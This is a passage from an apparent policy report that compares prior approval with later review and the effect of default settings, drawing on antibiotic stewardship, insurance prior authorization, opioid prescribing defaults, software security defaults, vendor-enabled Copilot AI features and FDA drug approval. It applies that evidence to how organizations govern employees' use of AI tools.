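Pharmacists in the four hospitals reached only 2,692 of 8,593 eligible patients, or 31%. Most of the hospitals gave the job to a single pharmacist who also had other duties. Doctors followed all of the pharmacists' advice in about 54% of the cases they reviewed. If the patients the pharmacists missed were like the ones they saw, later review fully corrected only about one inappropriate prescription in six.

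Staffing seems to have mattered more than the choice of rule. Two of the hospitals switched from softened approval to later review. The one with the most admissions kept a single pharmacist throughout, and the share of patients on vancomycin (one of the three drugs) who were reached fell from 25% to 13%. The other went from one pharmacist to four, and its share rose from 18% to 43%.

Later review would help more patients if doctors applied what they learned from reviewed cases to the rest. Engel-Dettmers, Al Naiemi and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect on the urology wards of a Dutch hospital in *Positive effects of audit and feedback on antimicrobial use in hospitalized patients*. They compared a year of reviews with the two and a half years before it and found benefits only among patients whose cases were reviewed.

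The reviewer's standing also affects whether doctors accept the advice. Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues (2024), in *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback*, examined 731 reviews at a Canadian hospital. Doctors fully accepted the advice in 82% of them, and were more likely to do so when the reviewer was a physician. Anderson's pharmacists, who worked in smaller hospitals with little or no specialist backing, had 54% of their advice accepted under later review.

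A shortage of reviewers causes different problems under each rule. Under strict prior approval, if no reviewer is available at night, the patient waits for a drug that may be urgent. Later review can wait until Monday, but a bad prescription continues if reviewers are too busy then. Jenkins and Tamma (2021) argue in *Thinking Beyond the "Core" Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions* that both rules wrongly make specialists, rather than the prescribing doctor, responsible for good prescribing.

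### What happens when review stops, and a randomized trial

Sangiorgi and colleagues studied carbapenems, a group of very broad antibiotics, at a 1,500-bed hospital in Rome. For six months, infectious disease specialists reviewed prescriptions and discussed the inappropriate ones face to face with the prescriber, usually within a day. In the year before the reviews, 36% of prescriptions were inappropriate, compared with 17% during the reviews and 19% in the six months after.

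The statistical model shows a jump of 14.9% in the first month without review, which Sangiorgi and colleagues call a rebound. They conclude that the benefit did not last. Their figures make this doubtful, because 19% is much closer to 17% than to 36%, and after a further check they attributed the rise to random variation. Other doctors may also have kept calling in infectious disease consultants, who wrote 23% of the prescriptions before the reviews, 37% during them and 34% afterwards. However, the hospital was also preparing for an accreditation inspection, and the researchers judged the earlier and later prescriptions in retrospect, using their own unvalidated tool.

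Large urban hospitals in Alberta ended prior approval when they stopped all their antibiotic stewardship work in May 2022. Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*, found that use of the formerly restricted drugs rose afterwards, but not significantly. When the hospitals piloted later review in January 2023, pharmacists thought 9.8% of patients needed a change.

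*Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Livorsi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest design. Ten US hospitals began reviewing the antibiotics of patients about to go home, one hospital every two weeks in random order, and the analysis covered 21,842 admissions. Doctors sent 21.9% of patients home with antibiotics before the reviews began and 21.8% afterwards, and the courses did not get shorter. Several earlier studies without randomization reported improvements from the same kind of review, which is a reason to be careful with the before-and-after results from Pennsylvania and Rome.

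The failure has several possible explanations. Eight of the ten hospitals already reviewed antibiotics during the stay, so the trial tested the effect of adding a second review. Each hospital's team looked at about 20 patients a week and gave feedback on about five. Only 207 of the 1,578 recommendations were to stop the drug; most concerned its duration, type or dose. The teams believed that doctors accepted 90% of their advice. Prescribing did improve among selected patients with uncomplicated infections whose charts the researchers read, so the reviews may have improved treatment without reducing antibiotic use.

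No meta-analysis seems to have compared prior approval directly with later review. *Association Between Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs and Antibiotic Use Globally* (Zay Ya, Win and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 studies with more than 1.7 million patients and found lower antibiotic use in hospitals and clinics with stewardship programs, whatever methods the programs used. Rittmann's *A Systematic Review on Feedback Interventions in Antimicrobial Prescribing* summarizes a newer analysis of 56 randomized trials, but these tested feedback in primary care. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, a 2023 review, cites a meta-analysis of six observational studies in intensive care, where later review reduced antibiotic use with no difference in deaths.

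Many hospitals use both methods. Of 89 Canadian hospitals in a recent survey, *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals*, 80 used later review and 33 required approval for particular drugs. There is some evidence for combining them. Anderson and colleagues mention a randomized trial in 15 community hospitals of one health system, in which antimicrobial use fell most where hospitals had both later review and specialists overseeing strict approval. Approval improves the first choice of drug, while review ends treatment that test results no longer justify.

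### Prior authorization in health insurance

American health insurers use prior approval on a far larger scale and call it prior authorization. Before the insurer will pay for certain drugs, usually expensive ones, the doctor must fill in a form explaining why the patient needs the drug. The insurer generally replies within one to five working days.

Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, measured the effect of requiring prior approval for drugs in Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, whose drug plans private companies run. Medicare randomly assigns a plan to low-income members who do not choose one, and the plans differ in which drugs need approval. The researchers could therefore compare similar people, in the same region and year, who did or did not need approval for a given drug. These patients pay almost nothing for covered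 drugs, so price did not distort the comparison.

Requiring approval cut the number of people using a drug by 26.9%. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took none. The substitutes were cheap and offset only 13.5% of the savings on the restricted drug. Altogether, the restrictions saved $96 per member per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork.

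To decide whether this is worthwhile, Brot and colleagues add up three quantities:

net benefit = (cost of the prescriptions prevented) − (their value to patients) − (paperwork on the prescriptions that go ahead).

Prior approval requires a form even for patients who should have the drug and get it. It therefore works best where few people have a good reason for the drug and many have a weak one, as with an expensive new drug that has cheap alternatives. Generic aspirin is the paper's example of a bad candidate. In the paper's simulation, extending the requirement to every drug would have cost more in paperwork than it saved.

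The value patients lose is uncertain. If the rule turns away exactly the people who value the drug least, the loss is about $56 per member per year. If it turns people away at random, the loss is about $207. After savings of $96 and paperwork costs of $10, the rule has a net gain of about $30 in the first case and a net loss of about $121 in the second. Brot and colleagues also estimated effects on health, but too imprecisely to rule out either serious harm or real improvement.

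Critics think insurers have the wrong incentive. In *Ban Prior Authorization*, Garden-Monheit and Freer point out that an insurer profits when it refuses care, and that some insurers have their own affiliates, including AI companies, decide the requests. A hospital pharmacist, by contrast, gains nothing from a refusal. The insurer's profit is a reason to doubt that the patients it turns away are always the ones with the least to lose.

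Prior approval did better than later lawsuits in a study of ambulance rides. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare spent $7.7 billion between 2003 and 2017 on 37.5 million regular rides to and from kidney dialysis, many of which did not meet its criteria. For years the government paid first and sued fraudulent companies later. Medicare then began to require approval in advance, starting with three states in 2014, adding five more and the District of Columbia in 2016, and expanding nationwide in 2022, according to the University of Utah's *Regulate before or litigate after*. Because the rule took effect at different times, the researchers could compare states with and without it.

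Prior approval cut the rides far more than the lawsuits did. Patients' health did not change, which indicates that most of the rides were unnecessary. Eliason and colleagues conclude that regulating in advance may be a more cost-effective way to prevent health care fraud than suing afterwards.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from when the useful information becomes available. An approver can tell before the ride whether a dialysis patient can travel by car, and so loses nothing by deciding early. Doctors usually don't know which bacterium a feverish patient has before giving the first dose, so an early decision is partly a guess. The ambulance companies also stood to make money from the rides, and lawsuits are a slow and rare form of later review.

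The antibiotic studies also differed in their starting conditions and in what they measured. Pennsylvania ended prior approval when antibiotic use was already falling under it. Anderson's hospitals had used neither prior approval nor later review before the study, and the approval they tried was not binding at night. Johns Hopkins found prior approval better on day one and later review better by day three. A study that counts only bad first prescriptions will therefore make approval look better, while one that counts total days of treatment may make review look better.

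### What carries over to AI

The lesson about reviewer capacity applies most directly to AI. An AI approval office with one employee will leave most requests unanswered, just as one pharmacist left most patients unreviewed. An agency that lets staff use a chatbot while their requests are pending, much as the North Carolina hospitals did with antibiotics, can expect to catch only the harms its reviewers have time to look for.

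People who review AI after it is in use have to produce their own test results. In a hospital, the laboratory reports culture results whether or not a reviewer asks for them. No such report arrives about an AI summary of a benefit claimant's file, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the files a few weeks into use. An approver can judge the risk of data leaks before use begins, however, as with the ambulance rides.

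Avoidance probably carries over to AI too, and may be worse there. A doctor who picks an unlisted antibiotic still leaves a record in the hospital pharmacy, but a caseworker who uses a personal phone leaves none with the employer. The surveys of workplace AI use bear on how often that happens. The North Carolina answers suggest that a softer rule does not remove the temptation, since doctors avoided a pharmacist who could only advise them after the fact.

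Other features of the hospital evidence do not carry over to AI tools. Waiting for prior approval does less harm for most AI tools than it does on a ward, because a delayed antibiotic can kill a patient, while a caseworker who waits a week for a chatbot loses some time. Hospital reviewers also have written guidelines on which drug suits which infection, which they can apply to a patient in minutes, but few organizations have an equivalent standard for a good AI summary. A pharmacist reviews one course of treatment for one patient, whereas an organization may approve an AI tool once and then use it on thousands of files. Mistakenly approving a tool therefore does more damage than mistakenly approving a prescription, but checking the tool properly also takes less work per use.

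The insurance studies are a better guide to how widely an organization should require approval. Under Brot and colleagues' formula, requiring a form each time a caseworker wants help rewording an email would be like requiring approval for aspirin, since nearly every request is reasonable and each one takes staff time. A tool that scores claimants for fraud has few legitimate users and can do a lot of harm, so the paperwork is small compared with the harm a refusal might prevent.

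## What happens when an organization's preset option changes

Prior approval and later review both need someone to make a decision, but much of an organization's software runs on defaults, which are settings the vendor chose that apply until somebody changes them. Researchers have measured how often people keep a default. There is less evidence that changing one reduces harm, partly because people who lose one way of doing something often find another.

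### How many people keep a preset

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each compared an opt-in choice, where people had to act to get something, with an opt-out choice, where they got it unless they refused. Presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was about 27 percentage points, so an option that 40% of people would ask for might reach 67% uptake if it were preset.

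The effect of changing the preset option varied widely. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 comparisons, not significant in ten and negative in two, and chance explains only about 2% of that variation. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. One of the largest was in pensions. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer preselected it, against 50% when they had to sign up.

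Psychologists offer three explanations for why people keep presets. Keeping a preset takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, or treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design involved each of these factors. Effort made no detectable difference. Presets worked better when they implied a recommendation or looked like the status quo, although the second result weakened under a stricter statistical check.

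The result for effort probably does not apply to workplace software. In most of the experiments, opting out took a moment. None of the pooled studies tested an obstacle like the one Chile once created by replacing a checkbox for refusing organ donation with a requirement for a notarized statement. An employee who dislikes a setting that only an administrator can change faces an obstacle closer to Chile's than to those in the experiments.

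In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* found that a preset for the desired behavior had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. An administrator with a month to study a setting may therefore be much less likely to follow the preset than a caseworker who clicks through a dialog box between two claims.

### Ten tablets instead of thirty

Before 2021, the prescribing software at Montefiore Medical Center in New York automatically filled in a quantity for most opioid painkillers, typically 30 tablets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that lowered the preset to 10 tablets at 18 randomly selected sites and left it unchanged at 18 others. Doctors could still enter any number. The analysis covers new prescriptions for 21,331 patients,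 from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

| | New preset, before | New preset, after | Old preset, before | Old preset, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 38.3% | 54.1% | 28.4% | 36.0% |
| Average tablets prescribed | 32.2 | 25.3 | 45.1 | 34.7 |
| Another opioid prescription within 30 days | 11.9% | 12.2% | 12.7% | 12.3% |

Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the new preset raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between sites, doctors and patients. Prescribing was already falling everywhere, so a before-and-after comparison at the sites with the new preset would have shown a gain of 16 points, about twice that estimate. The share did not fall back in the following year. But even with the new preset, doctors wrote 46% of prescriptions for more than ten tablets, which suggests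 that professionals readily override a preset when they have a particular patient in front of them.

The effect on total quantity is less certain. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate 2.1 fewer tablets per prescription, but the unadjusted average fell by 6.9 tablets at sites with the new preset and by 10.4 at the others. The estimate therefore depends on the statistical model, and a few very large prescriptions strongly affect the averages.

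Too small a preset could also leave patients in pain. Over the next 30 days, patients at the two sets of sites did not differ significantly in repeat prescriptions, emergency visits or hospital stays. But among patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, compared with patients on the less controlled ones. These results come from exploratory analyses and would need a further trial to confirm them. The trial did not measure addiction or overdose, the harms the smaller quantity is meant to prevent.

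Removing a preset altogether may work too. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* reports that tablets per prescription fell by 15% in an emergency department that removed a preset of 20 tablets, so that prescribers had to enter a number themselves. But this was a before-and-after comparison, which the Montefiore trial gives reason to distrust, and Bachhuber and colleagues describe the results of the two earlier studies of this kind as mixed.

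### A security setting for millions of organizations

A software vendor can change a preset for far more people than any hospital can. In October 2019, Microsoft began giving new business customers settings called security defaults, which require staff to confirm some sign-ins by a second method, such as a phone app, and block older sign-in methods that cannot ask for one. With these settings on, a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account. Earlier customers got them only if they turned them on.

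In 2022 Microsoft began extending its preset security settings, called security defaults, to existing customers. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that security defaults already protected more than 30 million organizations, which had 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Weinert added that most customers left the settings on. An undated Microsoft page about its security work says that 94% of 20 million customers on free plans did so.

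The 80% figure compares two groups that already differed in many ways. The protected organizations were mostly new customers, and some may have been small or barely used accounts that attackers had little reason to target. Customers who switched the settings off may have done so because they relied on old software, which is itself easier to attack. On the other hand, the comparison group included the protected organizations themselves and firms that had replaced the preset with stricter rules of their own, which would make the protection look weaker than it is. An experiment would have switched on the settings for a random half of the eligible organizations and compared the two halves a year later. Microsoft could have done this during its staged rollout, but it started with the organizations it judged a good fit.

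The settings probably prevent many break-ins, since they block a known method of attack. Weinert reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts had no second sign-in check. Even if 99% of all accounts had lacked one, those accounts would have been about ten times as likely to be hacked as the rest. Some of that gap may come from other precautions that careful organizations take.

It is unclear from the 94% figure why people kept the preset. Some administrators agreed with it, and others probably never knew it was there. Microsoft also made the preset easy to keep by starting with customers who were not using the older sign-in methods, so the change would disrupt little of their work. It gave their administrators 14 days to postpone or refuse the change. An organization that wants to tighten its AI settings could likewise start with teams whose work the new settings would not stop.

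### Blocking macros, and what attackers did next

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. For years criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded recipients to click a button that ran them. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block one older kind of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 that it would also block the main kind of macro by default in files from the internet. The changes began to reach users in 2022, according to the security company Proofpoint.

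Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in email fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as The Record reported in *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). The fall began before Microsoft's default block took effect, so attackers may have started changing methods when they heard the announcement, or something else may have contributed. Microsoft withdrew the block in July 2022 after complaints from customers, some of whom presumably used macros for ordinary work, but restored it within weeks.

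Over the same months, the number of campaigns using container files (which bundle other files, like ZIP archives) and Windows shortcuts rose by 175%. The use of shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%. Office blocks macros in documents that Windows has marked as coming from the internet, but the new file types could get around that marking or install malware without a macro. The percentages do not show whether attacks fell overall, because a rare method can multiply many times and still add few attacks.

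Another security company's figures suggest that attacks did not fall overall. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* credits the macro block with a 32% fall in known malware files in 2022, to 505,838. Yet Trend Micro's detections of previously unseen malware rose from 2.5 million to more than 3.7 million. Together, the two counts grew by about 30%. They measure what Trend Micro caught, not how many computers were infected, so the block may still have protected users if the replacement methods worked less often. Proofpoint's later summary describes criminals as still trying one technique after another, without all settling on one reliable method. Constant experimenting takes up attackers' time, which is a benefit even if the number of attacks does not fall.

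Like the doctors who chose unlisted antibiotics, staff who lose one chatbot can turn to another. If an agency blocks the most popular chatbot, visits to it will fall sharply, and a report that counts only those visits will make the block look like a success. The agency therefore needs to count the use of every AI tool before and after the change.

### Outside approval of software changes

Many companies that run software also require a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote a change, to approve it before it goes live, much as default-deny requires approval before anyone uses an AI tool.

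Forsgren, Humble and Kim studied outside approval of software changes in the research program DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) and in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. They surveyed people who work on software about four results: how long a change takes to go live, how often the team releases changes, how long it takes to recover from a failure, and what share of changes fail. Teams that needed outside approval did worse on the first three and no better on the fourth. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

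A later survey, the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. It also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures, according to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*. More approvals were associated with slower work and larger, less frequent releases, which tend to fail more often. DORA still recommends that a colleague on the team review each change, and that automated tests catch problems early.

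Waiting for a board can raise the failure rate. Suppose a team makes 30 small edits a month and each has a 2% chance of containing a fault. If the team releases five at a time, each release has a 1 − 0.98⁵ = 10% chance of failing. If a monthly board makes the team release all 30 together, the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%, and someone must then find the fault among 30 edits instead of five. The expected number of faults is 0.6 a month either way, so part of the difference comes from counting failures per release. Boards may also catch some faults. If approval makes releases larger and the failure rate stays the same, each edit may have become slightly safer.

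The surveys also rely on respondents' estimates of their own failure rates. According to LaunchDarkly's *Top 3 takeaways from the State of DevOps 2019 report*, the weakest teams reported that 46% to 60% of their changes failed, which is presumably a rough guess. A failed change counts once whether it breaks a button for an hour or exposes a customer database, so the figures could miss the benefit of a board that prevents only rare disasters.

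The correlation also doesn't show whether the boards or the failures came first. DORA warns that organizations often add approvals after a run of failures. If so, boards would be most common where software was already breaking, and any benefit would be hard to detect. Randomly assigning boards to some teams would separate the two explanations, but this research relies on surveys.

The DORA observation that applies best to AI is that a board far removed from a change may not understand its effects. An AI approval office may know equally little about how caseworkers use a summary, and a caseworker's colleague is better placed to notice that one has left out something important. But software teams usually learn quickly that a change has failed, because the service breaks, and they can often restore the old version. Data leaks and slow biases are harder to notice quickly and harder to undo, so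 the DORA results are weak evidence against outside approval for those harms.

### AI features that a vendor switches on

Software companies now set presets for AI features inside products that organizations already own. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, sells an AI assistant called Copilot and reversed its preset for business customers within a year. In November 2025, GitHub confirmed that if a parent enterprise had left a Copilot policy unconfigured, the policy would be disabled for the organizations under it (GitHub, 2025). In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that new AI models would be on unless an administrator opted out.

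Administrators had 28 days to choose before the change took effect, and GitHub kept any choice they had already made about a particular model. The change did not apply to models whose weights anyone can download or to models that GitHub's data retention agreement does not cover. On 22 October GitHub extended the rule to Copilot features, including automatic code review and connections to outside tools and data (Digital Matters, *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement*, 2026). Features still in preview stay off.

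Microsoft is making a similar change to its office software. According to its documentation, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has been on by default in Microsoft Copilot since January 2026 for most commercial customers, but off by default for those in the UK, the European Union and EFTA countries. From 9 December 2026 it will be on by default for these customers too, unless they have chosen otherwise (ChangePilot, *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, 2026).

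| Setting | If the administrator had never chosen | Date of change | If the administrator still does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI models in GitHub Copilot | Off | 26 August 2026 | On |
| Other released features in GitHub Copilot | Off | 22 October 2026 | On |
| Claude in Microsoft Copilot (UK, EU and EFTA) | Off | 9 December 2026 | On |

When a vendor keeps adding new models and connections to an approved product such as Copilot, the organization's rule is default-permit in practice, and the vendor makes the first decision. The organization may still believe its rule is default-deny because it checked Copilot carefully before approving it. Employees who see a new model in their menu will probably assume that their employer has approved it, since a preset looks like a recommendation.

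The switch can also change where data go. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, Lamanna (2026) announced that European customers would get Claude within the boundary, Microsoft's arrangement for handling their data in the region. The boundary does not cover British customers. ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has announced no commitment to process their data in the UK, and cites press reports that their Claude requests go to the United States. Before the switch, a British agency that had already approved Copilot would need to check again where its data would go.

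A vendor can also override a choice that an administrator has made. ChangePilot reports that Microsoft will keep a setting of all users, no users or named groups, but customers who allowed Claude only in Copilot's office apps will have it switched on for all users, because Microsoft is retiring that option. In an August 2026 notice to administrators, Microsoft said that two controls would no longer restrict Copilot's chat in its mobile app. The change affected employees who were already allowed to use the chat on other devices, so its practical effect may be small. Still, an organization that relies on a vendor's settings to enforce its rules has to check that those settings keep working.

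If 94% of customers on free plans keep a security preset, many small organizations will probably keep an AI preset too, especially those with nobody assigned to read vendors' notices. Large firms whose administrators follow changes to presets may behave more like the people in the experiments who had longer to decide. GitHub could find out how its own customers behave, since it shows administrators how many of their policies remain unconfigured.

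Vendors' motives differ between security presets and AI presets, however. Microsoft and its customers both lose when an attacker breaks into an account, so a security preset that customers never examine will usually serve them well. With AI features, the vendor gains from wider use, while the customer bears most of the damage if a summary is wrong or a document goes to a company that the customer's lawyers never assessed. AI presets also save time, since GitHub's administrators no longer have to approve every new model by hand, and developers do not lose weeks of useful work waiting for a busy administrator to notice a new one.

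GitHub is considering a third arrangement, in which administrators must choose a policy instead of inheriting one, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026). There is a little evidence on the effect of requiring a choice. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% agreed to donate when donating was the preset, 42% when refusing was the preset, and 79% when they had to choose without a preset. The opt-in form had therefore understated people's willingness to donate. Organizations required to choose a policy for AI features could decide either way, but the decision would be their own. However, someone would have to understand the question, and GitHub would ask it only once, for a policy that covers every later model.

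## Drug approval: what review before sale catches and misses

In 1962 the US Congress switched the rule for new medicines from default-permit to default-deny. Until then, a company could sell a drug 60 days after applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unless the agency objected, as Clarke explains in *50 Years*, an account on the FDA's website. Under the new law, a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Decades of records under this rule, which regulators call premarket approval, show which harms a careful review finds before use and how long it takes to discover the others.

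### How the default changed

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The company's laboratory had checked only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. About a month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association tested the liquid for toxicity and found a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time FDA inspectors recovered the remaining stock, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI. In response, Congress required companies in 1938 to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

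Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, was harder to catch because the damage appeared months later, in the patients' babies. Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved it, and thousands of children were born with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States, a newly hired FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused the application because the company's evidence of safety was more anecdotal than clinical. The old law still applied, so the company could have sold the drug if an overworked reviewer had let the 60 days pass without objecting.

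American patients received thalidomide even though the FDA had not approved it. The company had distributed it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and some of them were treating pregnant women. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links 17 American births to the drug. Companies routinely sent doctors new medicines to try out on patients, and the harm came through this trial use, which the approval rule did not control. An AI pilot that a team starts while its request is pending can cause harm in the same way.

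The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, to use well-controlled studies, and to report serious side effects after sale. It gave the FDA 180 days to evaluate an application. The FDA also had to judge whether the drugs it had cleared for safety since 1938 were effective. An organization that moves from default-permit to default-deny for AI has the same kind of backlog, because its staff already use tools that never went through the new check.

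### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

The company that wants to sell a drug produces the evidence, and government staff judge it. The FDA describes the steps as follows.

1. The company tests the drug on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people.
2. It runs three phases of human trials, typically on 20 to 80 people, then up to about 300, then several hundred to about 3,000.
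3. It submits an application, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review.
4. A team of doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists looks for weaknesses in the studies, and inspectors visit the factory.
5. The FDA approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems. The company can then add evidence, ask for a hearing or withdraw.

Approval means the drug's benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Because the company has an interest in the trial results, each year the FDA also inspects 300 to 400 of the doctors who run trials and compares what they reported with the patients' records. About 3% of these inspections find something as serious as falsified data.

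When an approving office relies on a vendor's brochure, the vendor supplies the evidence, as a drug company does, but nobody checks the records behind it.

### What a clean trial can rule out

A trial may miss a harm because too few people took part. If a harm affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that it affects none of n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a given complication. Drug companies use it too, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one sex or age band.

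| Study in which nobody suffered the harm | People or cases | Highest true rate the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 trial, at the top of the usual range | 80 | 1 in 27 |
| Phase 2 trial, at the top of the usual range | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 trial, at the top of the usual range | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI pilot | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients, the largest usual size, has a 5% chance of including no cases. A trial of that size that finds no cases can therefore only just rule out a harm that common, and cannot rule out a rarer one. Real trials can rule out less because some participants take a placebo. If half of them do, a trial of 3,000 that finds no cases could still miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 500. According to MDedge, a medical news site, most of the trials on which the FDA bases its approvals enroll fewer than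 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A harm that takes a year to develop would not appear in such a trial, however many patients took part.

Harms that also have other causes are even harder to find, because a trial has to compare how often they occur with and without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack in a given year anyway, and a drug raises that to 1.5%. A trial would need roughly 7,700 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

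Suppose the benefits agency checks 300 chatbot summaries against the files and finds no invented spouse. The true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 cases a year, that would mean up to 100 claimants with a false fact in their summary. If 60 of the 300 files came from one group of claimants, the rate for that group could be as high as 5%. If the checkers would notice only half of such errors, the upper limit for the whole pilot doubles to 2%.

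Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 summaries without an error. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. The agency could spare that time for a tool that saves 3,800 hours a year, as in the earlier example, but not if it had to repeat the check every time the supplier replaced the model. Unlike a drug company, the agency can test on old cases without putting anyone at risk, so the limit on its testing is the time that checking takes.

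The formula can also overstate how common a side effect is. If doctors first report a side effect after a drug goes on sale, and none of 3,000 trial patients had it, companies following the regulators' guidance will estimate its frequency from the 3/n limit, which is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower.

### What comes to light after approval

About a third of new drugs have a safety problem that the FDA did not know about, or did not consider serious enough to act on, when it approved them. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017, abstract reprinted in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*) followed all 222 new types of medicine that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been the subject of at least one safety action after approval. The FDA had added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and issued 59 public safety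 messages. Companies or the agency had withdrawn three drugs. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

Only three of the 222 approved drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that the FDA seldom approved a drug that did more harm than good. Usually it learned something that changed who should take the drug or what doctors should watch for, and the drug stayed on sale. The 4.2 years also overstates how long it took to detect at least some of these harms, because it includes the time the FDA took to act. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said that the analysis could not show whether the FDA was finding the right number of problems, but that linked medical records might reveal them sooner.

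*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that reached the market on early evidence were later subject to a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with Downing's 32% because the study also counted ordinary warnings, which made up most of the total. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning.

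The people who noticed these harms were mostly doctors and patients who reported them voluntarily. According to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, which summarizes earlier American research, voluntary reports contributed to 52% of the FDA's safety changes to drug labels in 2010, compared with 16% for clinical trials and 11% for studies of how the body processes a drug. In 2009, voluntary reports contributed to 76% of new boxed warnings.

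Voluntary reporting works best when a harm is unusual and follows soon after the drug, as the sulfanilamide deaths did, and badly when the harm looks like something that happens to patients anyway. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a drug with a common harm that voluntary reports failed to expose.

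### Rofecoxib, from approval to withdrawal

American and European regulators approved rofecoxib in 1999 for arthritis and other pain. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial comparing it with naproxen, an older painkiller. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen patients. The difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and it was initially attributed to naproxen. The rofecoxib label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004 a trial against a placebo, which could not have prevented heart attacks, showed a higher risk with rofecoxib after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month.

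More than 80 million people had taken the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply that number by the trial's excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases. This is probably too high, because it applies long-term patients' risk to every user. In their data, the risk rose only among people who had taken the drug continuously for more than three months.

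They also asked how early the records of British family doctors could have revealed the harm. One analysis compared each patient who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient at earlier dates, to see whether the illness tended to follow recent use of rofecoxib. It could have detected a significant risk two years after the drug went on sale, and a comparison with other rofecoxib users could have detected it after three.

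Two years may be optimistic because the researchers knew which drug and which illnesses to examine. A regulator in 2001 would have had to screen many combinations and would have met false alarms. Comparing patients with their own past can also exaggerate a new drug's risk. As use of the drug grows, patients are more likely to have a prescription on recent dates than on earlier ones, whatever its effects.

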